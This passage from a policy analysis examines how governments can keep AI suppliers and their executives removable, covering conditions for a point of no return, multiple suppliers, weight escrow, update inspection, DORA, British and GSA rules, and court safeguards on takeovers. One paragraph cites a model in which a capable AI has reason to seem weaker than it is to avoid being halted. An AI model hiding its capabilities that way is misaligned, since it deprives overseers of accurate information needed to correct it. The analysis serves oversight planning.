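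Leverage over the executives may therefore belong to a few people and do little for everyone else. In an example Mohseni computes, a small group controls the computing and supply chains that AI needs. The group does well until AI is almost independent, while the rest of the population comes to rely on other people's goodwill much earlier. A chipmaker with leverage over the executives could use it to get a higher price without raising the benefit claims.

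The model depends heavily on its assumptions. Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, bargains harder, loses less from conflict and can do people more harm. Most of the results also treat each side as a single bargainer, although a real government, its army and its banks may want different things.

A side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the other side may do better to act while it still can. If the executives offer to accept outside supervision in two years, the minister should ask who will be able to enforce it by then.

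### Five conditions for a point of no return

In the earlier worked example, the point of no return came when removing the executives would do more harm than leaving them in place. A government could reach that point just by losing its fallbacks. The five conditions below describe a worse situation, in which the government cannot remove the group even if it is willing to accept any amount of harm.

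| Condition | How to check it | Does it hold in late 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No comparable rival | Give rivals' models the same work and compare the results | No |
| No working fallback | Switch the system off for a day and do the work another way | Not in the known cases, but unknown for many services |
| Armed forces cannot act without the supplier | Run an exercise without its models | Apparently not in the United States |
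| Nobody else can inspect the systems | Plant a flaw in a copy and see whether outside auditors find it | Partly |
| The group can secure its physical supplies alone | Trace who provides its power, chips and repairs, and how long its stocks would last | No |

**Rivals.** On Cotra's estimate from June, the leading companies are close together, and open-weight models are not far behind.

Fable 5's users and some Pentagon staff could still work without the AI they lost, but they had not relied on it for long. No survey has measured how many essential services could keep running if they lost theirs.

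The Pentagon probably would not have ordered Claude's removal during a war if it thought the armed forces could not fight without it. But the six-month phase-out suggests that some classified work had come close to being unable to continue without Claude.

The condition about **inspection** is the closest to holding, because investigators have no proven way to clear a large model of suspicion, even with its weights and training records.

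Leading AI companies depend on others for physical supplies. They buy their chips, and some rent computing power from a competitor. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income. A company with so small a share would struggle to run its own mines, power stations and chip factories.

These conditions protect the executives in different ways. If there is no rival or fallback, an administrator can keep the existing models running. But to do that, she needs police or soldiers who can get her into the building and a power company that follows her orders. The executives would be hardest to remove if they could supply themselves and the armed forces depended on their models.

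A company might hide how close it was to independence from society. Mohseni shows that if people would halt an AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to seem weaker than it is, whether or not it means them harm. Executives who expected their company to be taken over as soon as it looked independent would have the same reason to keep buying electricity from the grid while they built up their own supply. Officials should therefore prefer evidence from outside the company, such as building permits and its suppliers' sales records.

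### Would competition keep the conditions apart?

As long as several companies sell similar models, an army can change supplier, a bank can keep a second account, and investigators can use one company's model to examine another's. The companies also compete for the same chips and electricity, which makes it harder for any of them to control the supply. Mohseni's result about competing suppliers seems to apply to the executives too. If the government can get the same service elsewhere, the executives cannot charge much for it or demand immunity from arrest in return.

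80,000 Hours gives some reasons why many AI companies might remain competitive. Progress could come less from expensive training and more from running models for longer on each problem, which more companies could afford. AI research might never speed up dramatically, or the speed-up might end soon enough for others to catch up. People who are powerful today will also fight hard to stay powerful.

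The five conditions should not be treated as independent, though. To use invented numbers, if each had a 20% chance of arising and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 0.03%. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that one company pulls far ahead, and that each condition has a 70% chance of arising if it does and a 7.5% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of all five rises to about 3.4%, roughly a hundred times higher. Cotra's argument gives a reason to expect this sort of link. A company far ahead of its rivals would also be the obvious supplier for the army and the hardest to inspect.

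Competition can also make some of the conditions more likely, because firms and armed forces racing their rivals to hand work to AI may give up their manual fallbacks sooner. Deliberately keeping several companies level is also hard, and Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves less time for making AI safe.

Competition between AI companies would not necessarily protect the public from the companies as a group. In Mohseni's model, AI developers bid against each other for people's help, which raises the price of that help to what it is worth. But its worth falls to zero once AI no longer needs it. The country could then replace the five executives with a rival company's executives and have just as little hold over the new ones.

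The executives will probably gain control of physical supplies last, because power stations and chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide. Robots like those in Forethought's scenario could shorten the construction time. Until the executives control those supplies, a government that has lost its rival AI suppliers and its fallbacks can still cut them off from power and chips or put someone else in charge of their company, provided its police and soldiers can act without the executives' models.

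## What arrangements keep an AI supplier removable?

The minister can do little to prepare in the week after the auditor's report. A second supplier, a spare copy of the models or a court with the right powers will help her only if someone arranged it years earlier, when nobody suspected the executives and the spending might have looked wasteful.

In the earlier decision model, preparation that cut the replacement time from 120 days to 40 would make removing the executives $70bn cheaper than leaving them in place. With a 1% chance of exposure each year, it would be worth up to $700m a year, and more if it also helped with ordinary outages. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* mentions a Google Cloud failure that affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026 and a 24-hour Microsoft outage in November.

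### Making the switch faster

One arrangement is to contract with several suppliers. The Pentagon had contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI by July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only one of their models cleared for classified work, so the other three companies could not readily replace Anthropic for that work.

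After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon agreed to put seven companies' technology on classified networks, partly to avoid "vendor lock". The Indian Express' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* reports that newer suppliers got clearance in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. Much of the earlier delay therefore came from the department's own procedures, unless it now checks suppliers less carefully.

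The switch was still slow. On 11 September, after the 180-day deadline had passed, the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. That would be about seven months after Trump's ban. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, although the reports of difficulty they cite are from March. The Pentagon could take this long because Claude kept working in the meantime.

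A list of seven companies also overstates the number of fallbacks. One of them, Reflection AI, had not yet released a model when it signed, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Federal News Network's commentary *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026) describes the companies as supplying different layers: SpaceX for connectivity, OpenAI and Google for models, and Nvidia for chips. Dividing the work this way stops one company from controlling everything, but it makes the parts harder to fit together, and a layer with only one supplier can still bring down the rest.

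Two suppliers can fail together if their models run on the same cloud or chips. Their models may also share a flaw if developers train them in broadly similar ways, as Planned Obsolescence expects. Before choosing a second supplier, the benefits agency should therefore ask where that supplier's model runs and whether it derives from the first supplier's model.

The agency could rehearse switching suppliers by sending a tenth of its claims to the second supplier all year, and all of them for one weekend every six months. The regular work would keep the second set of prompts up to date. The full switch would uncover problems such as an expired certificate or a department that nobody had told about the new system, and would show how long replacement takes.

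The agency would have to pay two suppliers and test every change to the benefit rules twice. Running successfully on the second supplier for a weekend also wouldn't prove that it could serve every other customer at the same time. The government would need to test that with a drill across many organisations, or reserve computing capacity for essential services.

An agency can more easily remove its AI supplier if it has enough staff to decide urgent cases by hand. Suppose a benefits agency receives 500,000 claims a month and 5% are urgent, such as those from people with no money for food. If an experienced official can decide ten claims a day, or 200 a month, the agency needs 125 officials for the 25,000 urgent claims. At $80,000 each, they would cost $10m a year. This would not help the other 475,000 claimants, but the agency could keep deciding urgent claims while it set up another model.

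Officials who never decide claims will forget how, and new rules will make their training outdated, so they would need to decide real claims without AI for a few days every month. The army could plan fuel deliveries without AI during one exercise a year. Bank payments move too fast for people to check each one, so the fallback would probably be older software with fixed rules, which would mistakenly block more legitimate payments.

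Toh and Mullins argue that the US government has steadily lost its ability to maintain its own technology since the late 1970s by outsourcing so much of the work. Palantir, for example, owns the Maven targeting platform even though taxpayers paid for its development. If the government owned such a platform, it could change the models inside it without negotiating with Palantir. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its technical skills, particularly in managing the data that military AI uses, and they accept that this will be less efficient at first.

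### Limiting what an update can do

A supplier's next update may contain sabotage, so customers need a way to examine it before it reaches their systems. An independent inspector could test each new version on a copy of the customer's work and sign it if it passes. The benefits agency's machines would reject any version not signed by both the supplier and the inspector. The agency could then give the new version 1% of claims and compare its decisions with the old version's before using it more widely.

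The US government adopted part of this in autumn 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, introduced a contract clause for language models. Contractors must give 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as replacing the model (Legal 500, *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026). The government can also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

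But executives who were secretly tampering with a model would not give notice. If the model ran on the supplier's own servers, the agency would need an inspector with direct access to them to compare the running model's hash with the approved one. Even then, the tests might miss hidden behaviour, as the audit experiments show. Inspection is better at stopping a hurried change after exposure, because the inspector then knows whom to suspect and can refuse to sign anything from them.

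Inspection also delays urgent repairs. AI is finding software flaws so quickly that a senior official at the Bank of France suggested regulators might set deadlines for installing security patches, CNA reports. A known flaw could stay unpatched throughout a 30-day inspection. The agency could reduce the delay by approving small repairs to the software around the model within hours and keeping the longer inspection for new model weights. The GSA clause has separate rules for emergency changes, but a supplier could falsely claim an emergency.

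### Running the models without the executives

**Copies held by a third party.** Software buyers have long used escrow, in which an independent company keeps a copy of the supplier's code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. For an AI system, the deposit would need to include the weights, the serving software, the prompts, and instructions for running them together. The escrow company could check each deposit's hash against the live model's. It should also load the copy onto rented machines once a year and run some old claims through it, because a missing file might otherwise go unnoticed until the arrests.

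The escrowed copy of the model would be encrypted. A court, a regulator and the escrow company could each hold part of the key, with any two parts enough to open it. Splitting the key would stop a single corrupt official from taking the model, but the copy would still give thieves another place to attack. Storing a few terabytes is cheap, but protecting them from foreign intelligence services and keeping enough chips available to run the model would cost far more.

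Stored weights go out of date if the supplier stops depositing new ones, but an archive of older versions would give the administrator a copy from before the tampering. If the supplier also had to deposit its training records, the executives could not easily erase evidence of what they had done.

The GSA clause requires contractors to help agencies export their data in standard formats, which makes it easier to change suppliers. But according to Legal 500, the contractor normally keeps the base model, and when the contract ends it must delete the versions it customised for the government unless the contracting officer orders otherwise in writing. This is almost the opposite of escrow. Deletion protects confidential data, but an agency can leave with all its records and still have to repeat months of training, so an officer worried about dependence should ask for a copy before the contract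 ends.

An AI version of special administration could give an administrator powers designed for AI. It could be triggered by strong evidence that a supplier's leaders had secretly altered an essential system or unlawfully threatened to stop it, rather than by insolvency. A judge could appoint the administrator for 14 days on that evidence and extend the appointment only after a full hearing.

The administrator would need authority over staff, credentials and rented data centres from the first hour. The law could also cancel contract terms that end customers' licences when an administrator is appointed, as regulators did with the largest banks' derivatives contracts. She would still need people who can run the system, so the government could pay engineers at cloud companies to learn it and take part in rehearsals. Paying each of the 34 specialists in the earlier rota a $100,000 annual retainer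 would cost $3.4m a year. Investors might demand a higher return from a company that a court could take over, which would make AI more expensive for its customers.

Recent US procurement rules make it easier to stop using a model than to keep it running under someone else. The final GSA clause lets the government suspend a model "at any time", FedScoop reports, but the finance minister is afraid to suspend the payments model. An earlier draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Baker Botts' *GSA’s new AI clause*. That would have helped more, because it would have weakened a legal threat to withdraw the service, though the supplier could still have switched off its own servers. GSA dropped the broad licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*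 (2026).

**Models trained to obey the law.** If AI systems do most of a supplier's work, the administrator will need them to cooperate. In the Planned Obsolescence post, Ajeya Cotra proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Companies would also need internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training a model differently, and an outside body would need to check that they had complied. For example, two people from different departments might have to approve every training run and send the outside body a copy of the records.

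A model trained this way should refuse an unlawful order to delay a donor's payment, and it should follow the court's administrator after the arrests. This would reduce the harm from leaving the executives in place and their ability to sabotage the systems. But a model cannot always determine what the law requires. In the Nexperia dispute, Dutch and Chinese courts issued conflicting orders to the same companies. The executives might also give the model a forged court order, so it would need a reliable way to check who was giving it instructions.

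Cotra also suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Police investigating the executives could then buy AI as good as the executives' own. But without exceptions for models such as Mythos 5, the rule would also put powerful hacking tools on sale, which could leave everyone less safe.

### What EU, British and American rules require

Two European regimes already supervise technology companies that many banks rely on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and Britain's critical third parties regime covered its first companies in July 2026. The GSA clause took effect on 19 October.

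| | EU: DORA | Britain: critical third parties | United States: GSA clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers it protects | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Financial firms | Agencies buying through GSA |
| Suppliers it covers | 19 designated companies | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in the first group | Contractors supplying language models that handle government data |
| Is a specialist AI developer covered? | Not by early December 2026 | None in the first group | Yes, when it supplies such a model |
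| Who plans for exit? | The financial firm | The financial firm | The contractor must support data export and migration |
| Can the authorities put new managers in charge? | No | No | No |

To decide which technology providers to designate as critical, EU supervisors collected registers of financial firms' technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A similar register for the whole invented country would show the minister which essential services used the executives' models.

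Supervision includes yearly risk analyses and on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* counts about 30 EU supervisors, with help from national authorities. That is a small team for 19 companies, some among the world's largest. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, add that regulators may have limited control over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their European subsidiaries.

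No specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic was on the EU list at the start of December. An official who helps direct DORA oversight told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably qualify, and an Irish central banker expected one to join "sooner rather than later", according to CNA. In Britain, MPs on the Treasury Committee recommended in January that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, but the first four designations only partly followed this recommendation.

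Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but they are on both lists mainly as cloud providers. A European bank that uses Claude through Amazon therefore relies on a supervised cloud provider and an unsupervised model developer. Better supervision of cloud providers would not have kept Fable 5 available in June.

British regulators can require designated suppliers to test how they would cope with particular failures, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The tests cover the supplier's ability to keep its own service running. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms, which remain responsible for their own contingency plans. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical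 Third Parties regime* (2026) advises these firms to test their response to disruption and review their exit arrangements.

DORA also requires banks to write exit plans for services that support critical functions, and the plans must be "sufficiently tested". A bank might meet this requirement by talking through a hypothetical failure, without moving any live work to another supplier. Outsiders can't easily tell how many banks have switched AI suppliers in a test. The US health department's search for alternatives to Claude after Trump's ban is not encouraging, because a working exit plan would already have listed them.

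All three sets of rules would leave much of the invented country exposed. DORA and the British regime would cover its banks but not its benefits agency or army. The GSA clause would help the benefits agency only if it bought through GSA. EU authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using a supplier, but the banks would then lose the payments model, and the executives would still control it.

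### Would removability give a government too much power?

A government that can replace any supplier quickly may use this power against an honest one. Suppose the next president wants the benefits agency to reject claims from districts that voted against him, and the current supplier refuses. If each switch takes ten days, he can replace five honest suppliers in 50 days and give the contract to a sixth that agrees. A supplier that was difficult to replace might have stopped him.

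The California ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic shows that this worry is reasonable. The Indian Express reported that Trump said Anthropic was "shaping up" while it was still excluded, which suggests that a company might regain business by becoming more cooperative. Linch, the reader who told Cotra that nationalisation was more likely, also worried that the administration could end up controlling when companies release models and what they train them to value.

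Keeping suppliers irreplaceable would be a poor defence against the bad president, because a supplier that no one can remove protects the public only while the people running it choose to. The five executives were hard to replace, and they did to certain districts what the president wants to do.

Taking over a supplier, though, needs much stronger safeguards than leaving one. A benefits agency with a second supplier and trained staff can buy elsewhere like any other customer, and the first company keeps its models and can sell them to others. But appointing an administrator or ordering the escrow opened gives officials control of the company's technology.

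Court approval is the most obvious safeguard when an administrator is put in charge of an AI supplier. A judge could require evidence of tampering, make the order temporary and forbid the administrator from changing the models except to keep them safe. The company should receive compensation if the accusation proves false. But courts may defer to the government during a war, as the Washington appeals court did when it refused to suspend Anthropic's designation.

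The law could also require several authorities to agree. If a judge, a regulator and a parliamentary committee each independently approved 90% of justified takeovers and 20% of unjustified ones, the rule for combining their votes would greatly affect how often each kind of takeover was approved.

| Approval needed from | Justified takeovers approved | Unjustified takeovers approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
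| Any one chosen in advance | 90% | 20% |
| At least two of the three | 97% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 1% |

Requiring all three authorities to approve a takeover nearly eliminates abuse but leaves more than a quarter of guilty groups in place. Requiring two of the three prevents more abuse and removes more guilty groups than relying on a single authority. These figures depend on the authorities being independent. If the president appointed all three, they might approve the same bad takeovers, and requiring more approvals would add little protection.

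Whoever asks for the takeover should also have no say in who runs the company afterwards. If a court chose the administrator from a list agreed before any dispute, the president could not use an accusation to put an ally in charge. Models trained to obey the law would also help, because they should refuse unlawful orders from the president as well as the executives, but they would not help if he first changed the law.
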